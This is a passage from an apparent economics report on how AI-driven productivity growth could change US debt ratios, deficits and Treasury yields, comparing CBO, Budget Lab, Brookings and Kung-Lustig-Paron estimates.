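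Ordinary fixed-rate bonds and TIPS behave differently if AI also changes inflation. Suppose real growth rises by two points and inflation falls by two points, roughly as Warsh hopes. Nominal GDP then grows no faster than before, so existing fixed-rate bonds shrink no faster relative to the economy. The government gets a windfall only on its TIPS, because lower inflation slows the growth of their principal. If inflation rose with growth instead, the government would gain more on ordinary bonds, but the higher inflation would bring it no gain on TIPS. Issuing both partly insures the government against misjudging AI's effect on prices.

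Treasury bills, which mature within a year, give the government almost no windfall of either kind. They make up about 22% of the debt, and floating-rate notes, whose interest changes with bill rates, make up another 2%. If the whole debt were in bills, the debt ratio in the explosive example would be about 108% after ten years, instead of 58%. If every bond had more than ten years left until maturity, the ratio would be about 18%.

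### Whether to lengthen maturities now

Selling more long bonds before yields reflect AI would make the government money only if it knew something that investors did not, even though the gap between 108% and 18% seems to be a strong argument for doing so. If investors already allow for a chance of explosive growth, the government pays for that chance in the yield. Selling many more long bonds would also push their yields up.

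The Treasury also announces its borrowing plans in advance, and GAO notes that any chance to save money by timing the market would probably disappear with the announcement. Officials think that sudden changes in the securities they sell would unsettle investors and raise borrowing costs over the long run.

Long-term debt has value as insurance. The government needs little protection in an explosive boom, when its debt ratio is falling and its tax base is growing quickly. It is most exposed if interest rates rise but growth does not, for example because investors become alarmed by the deficit, or because companies borrow trillions of dollars for data centres that earn less than expected. Long bonds would then delay the rise in the government's interest costs. They would be a bad choice if AI lowered rates, whether through an investment bust or through workers saving against the loss of their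 jobs, because the government would keep paying today's yields for decades.

This insurance has become more expensive as thirty-year yields have risen. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a panel of dealers and investors, links the rise in rates since August partly to stronger economic activity and the borrowing that goes with it in its November *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*. In November 2026, the Treasury sold three-year notes at 4.627% (EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Three-Year Note Yield Falls to 4.627% at Auction* (2026)), and thirty-year bonds yielded about 5.3%. Bills cost close to the Fed's rate of 3.75% to 4%, so moving $1 trillion from bills to thirty-year bonds would add about $14 billion a year to interest costs at first.

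The average maturity of US debt is 71 months, near the top of its range since 2000, because the Treasury has increased both its bills and its longest bonds. In recent quarters, though, it has relied heavily on bills. It planned to borrow $739 billion from private investors between July and September 2026. With its note and bond auctions unchanged, $409 billion of new bills would cover just under half of that and pay for buying back older securities. The buybacks, which are meant to make old bonds easier to sell, also shorten the debt slightly. In August, the Treasury offered to buy up to $2 billion at a time of bonds with ten to thirty years left, and from late September at least $4 billion (U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026)). These amounts are tiny compared with the total debt.

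The advisory committee concluded in 2024 that bills should average about 20% of the debt. In November 2025, Citigroup estimated that they would pass 26% by the end of 2027 unless the Treasury sold more long-term debt (Advisor Perspectives (2025)). Keeping the share at 20% instead of 26% would require moving about $1.9 trillion into longer-term debt. Moving all of it into thirty-year bonds would cost about $26 billion a year at current yields, or 2.5% of this year's interest payments. The government would save money if bill rates over the next thirty years averaged more than about 1.4 percentage points above today's.

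## Budget projections under AI productivity gains

If interest rates rise as much as growth, extra growth lowers the debt ratio mainly by improving the primary balance. The size of that improvement depends on tax law and the rules for each kind of spending. Budget forecasters built their models of these rules to study small changes in growth, so the models suit the modest path, which adds at most one percentage point of growth a year.

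The forecasters use two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a company doubles its machines and each worker produces more per hour, its labour productivity has risen, but its TFP may not have.

### From productivity to taxes and spending

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that AI raises TFP growth in private businesses outside farming from the 1.1% a year that CBO projects to 1.6%. These businesses make up about three quarters of the economy, so the change directly raises annual GDP growth by 0.38 percentage points. Higher productivity also leads companies to invest more, and GDP is about 5% higher after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty.

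Most of the extra GDP reaches people as wages or profits, which the government taxes. Federal revenue is 17.5% of GDP, so if the average rate stays the same, each extra $100 of GDP brings in about $17.50. Bracket creep adds slightly more, because the income thresholds for higher tax rates rise with prices but not with real wages. Under a tax of 10% on the first $50,000 of income and 20% on anything above, someone who earns $60,000 pays $7,000, or 11.7%. If real pay rises to $66,000, the tax is $8,200, or 12.4%. In practice, CBO expects half a point of extra TFP growth to raise revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after three decades.

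Spending matters much more, because most of it does not keep up with GDP. Dynan and colleagues set out how CBO treats each programme:

| Spending | How it responds to faster growth |
|---|---|
| Social Security pensions, new retirees | Rises with wages |
| Social Security pensions, existing retirees | Rises only with prices |
| Medicare (health insurance for older people) | No change for ten years, then rises with GDP per person |
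| Medicaid (health insurance for poorer people) | Like Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Food assistance, veterans' benefits and other benefits | No change |
| Defence and other programmes that Congress funds each year | No change |

Suppose AI leaves wages 10% higher in twenty years than they would have been. Someone who retires that year gets a pension about 10% larger, but someone who retires today gets only the usual inflation adjustments. Total pension spending therefore rises by less than 10%, while the economy grows by the full 10%.

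Faster growth can spread the cost of Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid over a larger economy, but it does not slow population aging and removes little of the cost. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) projects that the number of Americans aged 65 or older will rise by about 15% over the next decade. Between 2026 and 2036, the growing number of beneficiaries adds 19% to Social Security spending and 20% to Medicare spending. Rising costs per person, after inflation, add another 41% to Medicare. Together, the three programs cost 9.8% of GDP in 2019, and CBO expects them to cost 12.2% in 2036.

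Dynan and colleagues changed one item in the table because they thought it implausible that spending on defence, roads and research would shrink relative to the economy forever. They assumed this spending would grow with GDP after the first ten years and a five-year transition. With that change, half a point of extra TFP growth lowers the debt ratio in 2056 by 39 points, from 175% to about 136%. Slower growth in spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of those points and higher revenue for 2. The other 7 come from a larger GDP reducing the existing debt as a share of GDP, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates.

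CBO assumes interest rates rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. If rates did not rise at all, the debt-to-GDP ratio would fall by another 12 percentage points. Surveys of past forecasts suggest that rates rise about half as much as growth, in which case the ratio would fall by about 6 more points.

The 30 points from spending are the weak part of this estimate because they require Congress to let retirees fall further behind workers, and most public services fall behind private spending, for thirty years. Dynan and colleagues point out that revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP over six decades, and neither has the non-defence spending that Congress funds each year. When the country got richer, politicians cut taxes or raised spending to match. If noninterest spending kept its share of GDP, the gain would be 9 points instead of 39. The Social Security formula produces part of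 the saving without any vote, so the likely figure is somewhere in between.

### CBO's rule of thumb

CBO also publishes rules of thumb for how its ten-year projections would change if the economy differed slightly from its forecast. If productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly than expected for ten years, the debt ratio is 2.5 points higher in 2035, according to figures Auerbach and Gale take from CBO's workbook. If the labour force grows 0.1 points a year more slowly, the ratio is 1.2 points higher. CBO describes the workbook's results as approximations of its full models' results. The effect should be roughly symmetric, so an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would lower the ratio by about 2.5 points.

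Other versions of the rule are stated in dollars of deficit, and CBO updates them every year. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) estimates that unfavourable changes in productivity, the labour force, interest rates and inflation would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036, on top of a projected $24.4 trillion. The 2024 edition gave a range of $142 billion to $324 billion for the decade to 2034.

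A rough calculation that holds spending fixed gives 2.1 points, close to the 2.5 points. Growth that is 0.1 points faster makes GDP 0.1% larger after one year and 1% larger after ten. Taxed at 17.8%, the extra GDP yields about $400 billion over the decade, which reduces debt by 0.9% of 2036 GDP. The larger GDP lowers a debt ratio of 120% by another 1.2 points.

The same reasoning can be used to compare projections. CBO expects spending, including interest, to be 24.4% of GDP in 2036. If GDP turns out 1% larger and spending stays the same in dollars, spending falls to about 24.2% of GDP. If revenue stays the same share of GDP, each extra 1% of GDP therefore cuts the deficit by about a quarter of a percent of GDP.

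This is why CBO's rule looks so much better for the government than the earlier example in which growth and interest rates both rose by a point. In that example, the primary deficit stayed at 2.5% of GDP, and the debt ratio still reached 120% after ten years. Scaling CBO's rule up tenfold would lower the debt ratio by about 25 points, mostly because CBO lets revenue grow with the economy while spending stays the same.

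#### The AI growth already in the baseline

CBO's own forecast assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the coming decade, which makes output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Fortune (2026). By the rule of thumb, the projected debt ratio would be between 122% and 123% without AI, rather than 120%. CBO has not published an AI assumption for later years.

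Other changes easily outweigh an effect of this size. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down some of the president's tariffs, and Auerbach and Gale calculate that losing half of the expected tariff revenue would add 5.9 percentage points to the debt ratio in 2036. Interest rates one percentage point above the baseline would add about 8 points. Offsetting the higher rates would take 0.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth on top of what CBO already expects from AI.

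### Who earns the extra income

The 39-point estimate assumes that everyone's income rises by the same proportion. Dynan and colleagues also modeled two cases in which only the richest fifth of households gain, one where wages and profits both rise and one where only profits rise.

| Who gains | Extra TFP growth per year | Extra GDP after 30 years | Fall in the debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 0.5 points | 16% | 39 points |
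| Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 0.5 points | 16% | 49 points |
| Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 1 point | 35% | 94 points |
| Richest fifth, through capital only | 1 point | 35% | 49 points |

Rising inequality improves the budget if the people who gain most earn wages as well as profits. Households in the richest fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households, so the government collects more from each extra dollar that goes to them. This assumes that Congress does nothing to help the other four fifths.

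The last row gives the same result as the second, although productivity grows by twice as much, because the government taxes income from capital lightly. Companies can deduct much of the cost of new equipment, so CBO puts the tax on the return to an extra machine at about 6%, and on the return to a new building at about 21%. Dynan and colleagues use 10% as a rough average. Profits from existing assets, and profits above the normal return, are taxed more heavily, at about 28%. The corporate tax takes 21%, and the tax on shareholders' gains takes only about 9% of what is left, because people can postpone it or avoid it by leaving shares to their heirs. Averaging the 10% and 28% rates and allowing for evasion gives 15%, which is 42% less than the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on average.

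Both capital-only growth and job losses would probably cost more than the table shows. In the capital-only case, 6% of workers end up unemployed or out of the labour force, but Dynan and colleagues did not estimate the extra benefits these people would claim. They also ran a version of the second row with 2% of workers displaced, but they assumed that other workers made up the lost output, and the result stayed at 49 points.

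### Ten-year estimates

The smallest AI estimate comes from *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller 2026), a memo by two staff members at Third Way, a Washington think tank. It applies CBO's rules of thumb to a forecast of AI's effect on TFP from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group. Real GDP is 1.9% higher in 2035 and the debt is $435 billion lower, which together would reduce the debt ratio by about 3 points. The memo gives the fall in the 2035 deficit as 0.3 points of GDP in the text and 0.1 in a note. The larger figure fits better with 1.9% more GDP.

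The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, bases its scenarios on a survey of economists and AI experts. In its middle scenario, labour productivity grows by 2.5% a year, and the 2035 deficit is 1.63 points of GDP lower than it would otherwise be. By the quarter-point yardstick, that reduction would take about 7% more GDP. It shrinks to 0.78 points if some people leave the labour force and the government spends more on those who lose their jobs, according to Gaudette and Moller. In the most optimistic case, the debt ratio levels off (Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026)). Keeping the ratio at today's level would also require the government to hold its spending steady, Fortune (2026) reports. Martha Gimbel, the Budget Lab's director, told the magazine that the result depends on how large the productivity gain is and how much the government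 has to spend in response.

The Budget Lab returned to the subject in July and again found a limited benefit, this time stressing the shift of income from workers to owners (Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026)). In a less favourable case, the revenue gain from rapid growth could be about half as large by 2030, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*

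The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) modeled AI productivity gains on the internet boom. Between 1995 and 2005, US productivity grew about one point a year faster than its long-run trend. A repeat would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and by $834 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, in 2036. The 2036 gain is about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit Reason expects if current policies continue. Reason's deficit projection is larger than CBO's because CBO assumes that temporary tax cuts expire on schedule.

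CBO's baseline deficit for 2036 is 6.7% of GDP, or $3.1 trillion. The largest estimate of how much AI could reduce it comes from Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, they find that a "once-in-a-generation" productivity shock could cut the 2036 deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP, to roughly 2%. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving that year at $2.2 trillion.

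By the yardstick, GDP would need to be about 25% higher in 2036 to produce a saving that large through growth alone. Smaller interest payments and cheaper health care would provide some of the saving, so 20% is a more reasonable guess. Even a 20% increase would take about 1.8 points of extra growth a year for a decade, which would double CBO's forecast for real GDP growth and is well beyond the modest path.

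### The five offsets

Harris and colleagues also list five ways an AI boom could raise spending or reduce revenue. Together these could offset more than half of the saving, or over $1.1 trillion in 2036. The deficit would then be at least 4.3% of GDP, about the level that keeps a debt ratio of 110% stable if nominal GDP grows by 4% a year.

#### Longer lives

AI could reduce deaths by improving diagnosis and treatment. Bove mentions an algorithm for spotting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that researchers associate with 17% fewer deaths among patients at risk. In the most disruptive scenario, the United States has 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036. If each cost $60,000 a year in pensions and health care, the total would be $180 billion, or 0.4% of GDP.

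AI could also make health care cheaper, so on net it could raise or lower the deficit. In an earlier paper on health spending, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) found that AI could raise the 2044 deficit by 1.63% of GDP or lower it by 0.82% of GDP, depending on whether it mainly affects death rates, prices or demand for treatment.

#### Income moving from wages to capital

Individual income taxes have raised 52% of federal revenue so far this fiscal year, and the corporate tax about 6%. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the average tax rate falls even while total income rises. The baseline in CBO (2026) does not include such a shift. It projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42% of GDP until 2036 and that domestic corporate profits will fall from 11.3% to 10%.

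The tax base could also shrink before productivity rises. Gaudette and Moller note that the investment boom lowers corporate tax receipts at first, because companies can deduct the cost of data centres and chips from their taxable income.

#### Fewer people working

In the disruptive scenarios, labour force participation falls by 3%, or about 6 million workers in 2036. Bove compares this to the drop during the Covid pandemic, except that this one would probably last. These people would stop paying tax on wages, and some would claim food assistance or disability benefits. If each cost the government $30,000 a year in lost taxes and extra benefits, the total would be another $180 billion a year.

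#### Higher interest rates

Harris and colleagues estimate that higher rates would add about $60 billion to the government's interest bill by 2036, which looks low. A one-point rise in rates would raise that year's bill by about $600 billion, so $60 billion corresponds to a rise of only a tenth of a point. A shock that adds well over a point to growth should raise rates by more than that. If rates rose by half as much as growth, the extra cost would be closer to $500 billion on the debt in CBO's baseline, and somewhat less on the smaller debt that a boom would leave.

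#### An arms race

If rival countries spend more on military AI, the United States may do the same, at an estimated cost of more than $350 billion over ten years, or about $35 billion a year. That is less than 0.1% of GDP, and small compared with the $500 billion of additional defence spending that the Trump administration has said it will seek.

#### Which offsets matter most

The rough costs above for longer lives, lost workers, interest and defence total about $455 billion. For the total to reach $1.1 trillion, the shift from wages to capital would have to cost about $650 billion. That is plausible if GDP is 20% higher, because the extra income would be about $9 trillion, and taxing it at a rate 7 points lower would lose roughly that much revenue. In Dynan and colleagues' figures, the gap between the tax rates on wages and capital is 11 points. Most of the damage to the budget would therefore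 come from the shift in income towards capital. Congress could reduce that damage by taxing capital more heavily, whereas the government has much less control over interest rates.

### Comparing the projections

| Projection | Growth assumption | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | AI adds 0.1 points a year to TFP growth | 2036 | Debt ratio of 120%, about 2.5 points lower than without AI |
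| Gaudette and Moller | GDP 1.9% higher | 2035 | Debt $435 billion lower |
| Budget Lab, jobs unaffected | Labour productivity grows 2.5% a year | 2035 | Deficit 1.6 points of GDP lower |
| Budget Lab, with job losses | Same | 2035 | Deficit 0.8 points lower |
| Reason | One extra point of productivity growth a year | 2036 | Revenue higher by 1.8% of GDP |
| Harris and colleagues, no offsets | "Once-in-a-generation" shock | 2036 | Deficit about 5 points lower |
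| Harris and colleagues, all offsets | Same | 2036 | Deficit less than 2.5 points lower |
| Auerbach and Gale, from CBO's 2025 analysis | 0.5 extra points of TFP growth a year | 2055 | Debt ratio 43 points lower |
| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 extra points of TFP growth a year | 2056 | Debt ratio 39 to 49 points lower |

Differences in assumed growth explain most of the spread in the ten-year results. Harris and colleagues found that growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable in their model. The treatment of displaced workers has the next largest effect, since it halves the Budget Lab's gain. The thirty-year results differ, at 43 and 39 points, partly because Dynan and colleagues let annual spending follow GDP in later decades.

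These projections also start from current law. Auerbach and Gale estimate that if Congress extends the temporary tax cuts and maintains government services, the debt ratio will reach 211% in 2056 instead of 175%. That adds 36 points, nearly as much as half a point of extra TFP growth would remove.

Growth assumptions can also change official projections for the same budget. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, reports that the president's 2027 budget leads to a debt ratio of 121% in 2036 on CBO's assumptions and 94% on the White House budget office's. If faster growth explained the whole gap, the rule of thumb would imply that the White House expects productivity growth about 1.1 points a year higher than CBO does.

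### A one-off gain or lasting growth

AI might raise output by a fixed amount as companies adopt it, after which growth would return to its previous rate. Or it might keep speeding up growth, for example by helping researchers find new ideas. After ten years, a forecaster could not tell from the size of the economy which had happened, but the two have very different effects on the debt.

Suppose the debt-to-GDP ratio is 100%, the primary deficit is 2.5% of GDP, and the average interest rate always equals the growth rate. The ratio then rises by 2.5 percentage points a year. Noninterest spending is 20% of GDP and follows any extra growth with a ten-year lag, as new retirees claim larger pensions and Congress raises budgets. AI raises annual growth by one percentage point, either for ten years or permanently.

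| Years from now | No extra growth | Extra growth for ten years | Permanent extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125% | 114% | 114% |
| 20 | 150% | 130% | 119% |
| 30 | 175% | 155% | 124% |

Under the ten-year boost, the saving peaks at 2% of GDP in the tenth year. Spending then catches up, and by the twentieth year the primary deficit is back to 2.5% of GDP. If the extra growth continues, spending stays ten years behind and the government keeps saving 2% of GDP a year. The permanent boost ends up lowering the debt ratio by 51 percentage points, compared with 20 for the temporary one, and the difference keeps growing after that.

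The internet boom was closer to the temporary case. It raised annual tax revenue by about 2.2% of GDP, mostly through taxes on capital gains, according to earlier Brookings research that Bove cites. Share prices then fell, and the budget improvement disappeared within a decade. Revenue from capital gains is a poor basis for permanent spending because it follows share prices rather than output.

### The growth these projections need

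Since the late 1940s, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses has grown by about 2.1% a year on average. The Budget Lab's middle scenario assumes 2.5% growth every year. Productivity grew faster than that during the internet boom of 1995 to 2005.

CBO projects real GDP growth of 1.8% a year and population growth of 0.3%, so output per person grows by about 1.5% a year. The Brookings shock would add 1.8 points, raising that growth to more than 3% a year for a decade.

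Slower labour force growth would reduce the benefit of any productivity gain. CBO's forecast for population growth is half what it was a year earlier, which means 2.4 million fewer people of working age in 2035. Reason calculates that even an extra percentage point of productivity growth would barely make up for the growth the country is losing to ageing, low birth rates and restrictions on immigration.

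Productivity gains from AI may also replace gains from other sources instead of adding to them. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived. Each technology may have kept growth going as the gains from earlier ones ran out. If AI does the same, productivity could keep growing at about 2% a year, and the debt ratio would still rise much as CBO projects.

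## Whether faster growth makes government debt safer

If AI growth improves the budget, the government should find it easier to pay its lenders, and its bonds should be worth more. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, finance economists at London Business School and Stanford, made this argument in April 2026 in the blog post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* and in a working paper. They offered it as an explanation of why Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models. Investors may be raising their growth forecasts slightly and accepting a lower yield because the government's finances look better.

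### Bondholders' stake in growth

Kung and colleagues compare government debt to a mortgage-backed security, whose owners receive the payments that homeowners make. Treasury investors similarly depend on future primary surpluses. Suppose GDP is 100, revenue is 20 and non-interest spending is 18, leaving a primary surplus of 2 for bondholders. If GDP grows by 10% and revenue rises in proportion while spending stays the same, revenue is 22 and the surplus doubles to 4.

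The US government runs a primary deficit, but its revenue responds to growth much more than its spending does. By CBO's rule of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for ten years, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending (benefits that continue without a yearly vote) falls by only $43 billion. The deficit widens by $388 billion, less than the $529 billion difference, presumably because CBO also assumes that slower productivity growth lowers interest rates.

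Kung and colleagues assume that Social Security spending rises by only 0.25% for each extra 1% of GDP in the first ten years, but by 0.81% after thirty years. They assume no automatic link between productivity and spending on Medicare, Medicaid and the programmes that Congress funds each year. This assumption is more favourable to bondholders than CBO's method, which ties Medicare to GDP per person after ten years.

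The argument also requires bondholders, not just taxpayers, to share in the government's gains and losses. Lustig (2026) contrasts two models of government debt in *America's Risky Debt*. In the safe-debt model, which he attributes to central bankers, future taxes adjust to pay for whatever the government borrows, so news about the budget does not affect bond prices. An AI windfall would then go to taxpayers. In the risky-debt model, taxes do not fully adjust, so bondholders lose when deficits grow and gain when they shrink.

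Lustig's evidence for the second model comes from days with major news about US deficits. Between 1997 and 2022, the value of outstanding Treasuries fell by a cumulative 21% on those days, almost all of it after the pandemic began. That supports the idea that bond buyers now pay attention to the budget, but the effect may not last, because those roughly three years also brought a surge in inflation.

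### The valuation

Kung and colleagues start from CBO's thirty-year projections and calculate what each year's primary surplus or deficit is worth today. They use a method from Jiang and Lustig (2022), who define a country's fiscal capacity as the present value of its projected primary surpluses. The discount rate is the Treasury yield plus 2.6 percentage points to compensate investors for risk, because tax revenue falls when the economy does.

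On this basis, the deficits that CBO projects up to 2055 have a present value of −$12.5 trillion. Investors pay $32.1 trillion for the debt, so if they are paying for future surpluses, the surpluses after 2055 must have a present value of $44.6 trillion. Kung and colleagues use this value so that the total matches the market price. They then add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, let real interest rates rise one for one with it in the long run, and keep the surplus after 2055 at the same share of GDP.

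| Present value | CBO baseline | 0.1 points of extra growth |
|---|---|---|
| Primary balances up to 2055 | −$12.5 trillion | −$11.2 trillion |
| Surpluses after 2055 | $44.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion |
| Total | $32.1 trillion | $33.4 trillion |

The second row hardly changes because two effects cancel. Thirty years of extra growth make GDP about 3% larger in 2055, but higher interest rates over the same period reduce the present value of later surpluses by about 3%. The whole $1.3 trillion gain comes from smaller deficits in the first thirty years.

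Half a point of extra growth adds $6.5 trillion and puts the 2055 debt ratio near 124% instead of 172%. This 48-point reduction is close to the 43 points in CBO's 2025 analysis of the same change. According to Blockworks' financial newsletter *The AI bull case for bonds*, revenue in the working paper's scenario reaches 20.1% of GDP by 2055 and spending falls to 18.9%. The paper's text puts the first primary surplus in 2035, but its chart suggests about 2043.

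#### From value to yields

According to the working paper's abstract, which appears in Lewis's *Money Supplies* (2026), the $1.3 trillion is 4.2% of the debt's market value and implies a fall of 71 basis points in nominal yields. US debt has an average maturity of about six years, so its price rises by roughly 6% when yields fall by one percentage point. The blog post gives 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another, without explaining the difference.

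Based on how yields have responded to past budget news, Kung and colleagues attribute about 39% of the predicted fall in yields to lower expected inflation, 44% to a lower term premium and 17% to a higher convenience yield. The real risk-free rate still rises by 0.1 points in their calculation, which is consistent with the Ramsey rule. The fall in yields also gives the Federal Reserve no reason to cut its short-term rate, because the neutral rate rises too.

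The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. At 71 basis points for each tenth of a point, half a point of extra growth would lower yields by about 3.5 percentage points, taking the ten-year yield from about 5% to 1.5%. Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a study for the German development bank KfW, assumes a fall of 30 basis points per tenth, less than half as much, and still calls this an extreme assumption. His simulation separates the effect of growth from the effect of lower yields:

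| Extra productivity growth per year | Debt ratio in 2056, yields unchanged | Debt ratio in 2056, yields fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185% | 185% |
| 0.2 points | 161% | 145% |
| 0.4 points | 139% | 113% |

Growth alone accounts for most of the improvement, although Bales leaves out the rise in interest rates that standard theory predicts.

#### Two figures for tax revenue

The blog post also gives two figures for how much revenue rises with each extra 1% of GDP, 1.07% and 1.53%. Bales uses 1.53%, which probably comes from CBO's ten-year rule, since the rule's $572 billion loss is roughly one and a half times what it would be if revenue fell in proportion to GDP. But over thirty years, the 1.53% figure implies that an extra half point of annual growth would raise revenue as a share of GDP by about 1.4 percentage points, ten times CBO's estimate of 0.14. The 1.07% figure gives a result much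 closer to CBO's.

The headline valuation seems to use the lower figure, 1.07%. A rough recalculation gives about $1.3 trillion with that figure and about $2 trillion with 1.53%. If the valuation does use 1.07%, bracket creep contributes only about $0.1 trillion of the gain, and nearly all the rest comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP.

### What uncertainty is worth

Kung and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about AI raises the value of the debt, even if expected growth stays the same. Because growth compounds, a rise in the growth rate adds more to GDP than an equal fall takes away. If growth is one point higher for thirty years, GDP ends up 35% larger, and if it is one point lower, 26% smaller. An even chance of the two therefore gives a larger average GDP than no change in growth.

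The effect on bondholders is similar in their model. One extra point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, and one point less lowers it by 87%, so an even chance of either raises its expected value by about 10%. They estimate that uncertainty of half a point in each direction is worth $0.7 trillion, and compare this to a call option, whose owner gains from large price rises but has limited losses.

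These percentages do not fit the main valuation, in which half a percentage point of extra growth raises the debt's value by only 20%. They are closer to a version with unchanged interest rates, in which the same extra growth adds $13.3 trillion, or 41%. In the main valuation, half a point of extra growth adds five times as much value as a tenth of a point, so the gain is almost proportional to the extra growth. Most of the value of uncertainty about growth seems to disappear once interest rates rise with growth.

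Bonds also have limited upside because they pay a fixed number of dollars. If every Treasury yield fell to zero, the debt would gain roughly a quarter of its value. Any further gain would require consumer prices to fall, which would make the fixed payments worth more. Blockworks extrapolated the $6.5 trillion estimate to three points of extra growth and got $39 trillion, more than the entire debt is worth today. The newsletter itself said this was probably too good to be true.

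Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, growth of 30% adds 28 percentage points to real interest rates. Better public finances could at most remove the few points that investors now charge for inflation and for the risk of holding long bonds. They could therefore explain lower yields if AI adds a few tenths of a point to growth, but they could not keep yields low in an explosive boom.

### Surpluses after 2055

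All of the debt's value in this calculation comes from surpluses that CBO does not project. With a discount rate of about 7% and nominal growth a little below 4%, a terminal value of $44.6 trillion would require a primary surplus of more than 10% of GDP every year after 2055. The government now collects about 17.5% of GDP in revenue and runs a primary deficit of about 2.5%. Few investors can be expecting a change of that size.

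Kung and colleagues reply that they are estimating only how the value of Treasuries should change when the growth outlook does, not whether Treasuries are correctly priced. In their view, the terminal value stands for whatever investors expect to happen, which could be a fiscal correction or financial repression (policies that hold down the government's interest rate at savers' expense). This is a fair defence of the $1.3 trillion, since none of it comes from the years after 2055, but it works only if interest rates rise exactly as much as growth. If they rise by more, the enormous terminal value shrinks.

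The table shows how much this matters. The first and third rows are the published estimates, and the other two assume that the effect of interest rates is proportional.

| Rise in real rates per extra point of growth | Value of 0.1 points of extra growth | Value of 0.5 points of extra growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |
| 0.5 points | about $1.9 trillion | about $9.9 trillion |
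| 1 point | $1.3 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| 2 points | about $0.1 trillion | about zero |

Past surveys of forecasters support the second row, which strengthens the argument. The last row applies if σ is 0.5, a common assumption, in which case growth does not raise the value of the debt.

### Swaps, spreads and inflation

The fiscal explanation needs only small changes in beliefs. Across the 17 model releases that Kung and colleagues cite, the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points per release over three days and by 9 basis points over fifteen days. If the yield falls 71 basis points for each 0.1 percentage point added to expected yearly growth, a fall of 9 basis points implies that investors raised their growth forecast by 0.013 percentage points per release, or about 0.2 points over all 17. This is much more plausible than the large fall in expected growth that the simple consumption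 model implies. Breakeven inflation and the term premium also fell, and the convenience yield rose very slightly, all as the fiscal explanation predicts.

To look for direct evidence that US debt had become safer, Andrews and Farboodi examined the prices of five-year credit default swaps on it. Apart from some movement early in the period around good-news releases, swap prices behaved much as they did at other times. Five-year Treasury yields did fall, so the choice of maturity does not explain the swap result.

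Lustig's work on US deficits suggests an answer, although it is not about AI. He reports that news about deficits raises yields through the term premium, expected inflation and the convenience yield, with no systematic effect on default swaps. A default swap pays out if the government misses a payment, but not if it pays in full with dollars that buy less. Stable swap prices are therefore evidence against a change in default risk, but budget news could also affect yields in other ways.

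Default swap prices can still respond to fiscal news in a country that borrows in its own currency. When investors sold British bonds over the Truss government's tax cuts in September 2022, the ten-year yield rose from about 3.5% to above 4.5% within four trading days, and the price of swaps on British debt rose sharply. Yields change about a tenth as much around an AI release, so the matching change in swap prices could be too small to detect.

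Corporate bonds provide another test. If good AI news makes the government safer but helps companies less, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen. Andrews and Farboodi found that the gap narrowed slightly, though not significantly, around good-news releases and widened around bad-news ones. This test is weak too, because the convenience yield would account for only 17% of a 9-basis-point fall, or about 1.5 basis points, and lower inflation expectations would reduce corporate yields as well. AI news also changes the risk of lending to companies that depend on AI, as Andrews and Farboodi point out.

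If better public finances were the main reason for lower yields, inflation expectations should fall more after good news than after bad. The evidence on this is mixed. Around good-news releases, breakeven inflation rose slightly at short maturities and fell at long ones, though only the falls at the longest maturities were even marginally significant. Around bad-news releases, it fell at every maturity.

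Long yields have also risen this year. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that analysts partly blamed AI investment for the May sell-off that took thirty-year yields to their highest since 2007. Any downward pressure on yields from better public finances has therefore been too small to offset the other pressures on them.

### Whether Congress would keep the windfall

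If spending and revenue kept pace with GDP from the start, the $1.3 trillion would disappear. Each year's primary balance would grow with the economy, and the higher interest rate would reduce its present value by the same percentage. Kung and colleagues assume that spending and revenue keep pace with GDP after 2055. They call this assumption conservative, but it still means that Congress lets most spending fall behind GDP for thirty years. In the past, annually funded spending and many benefit programmes have kept pace with GDP, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*.

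Congress could also use the money for tax cuts. In 2001, CBO projected cumulative surpluses of $5.6 trillion. Kung and colleagues write that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Bales says two wars, the financial crisis and the pandemic also helped make the projection obsolete. He sees the 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, as repeating this pattern.

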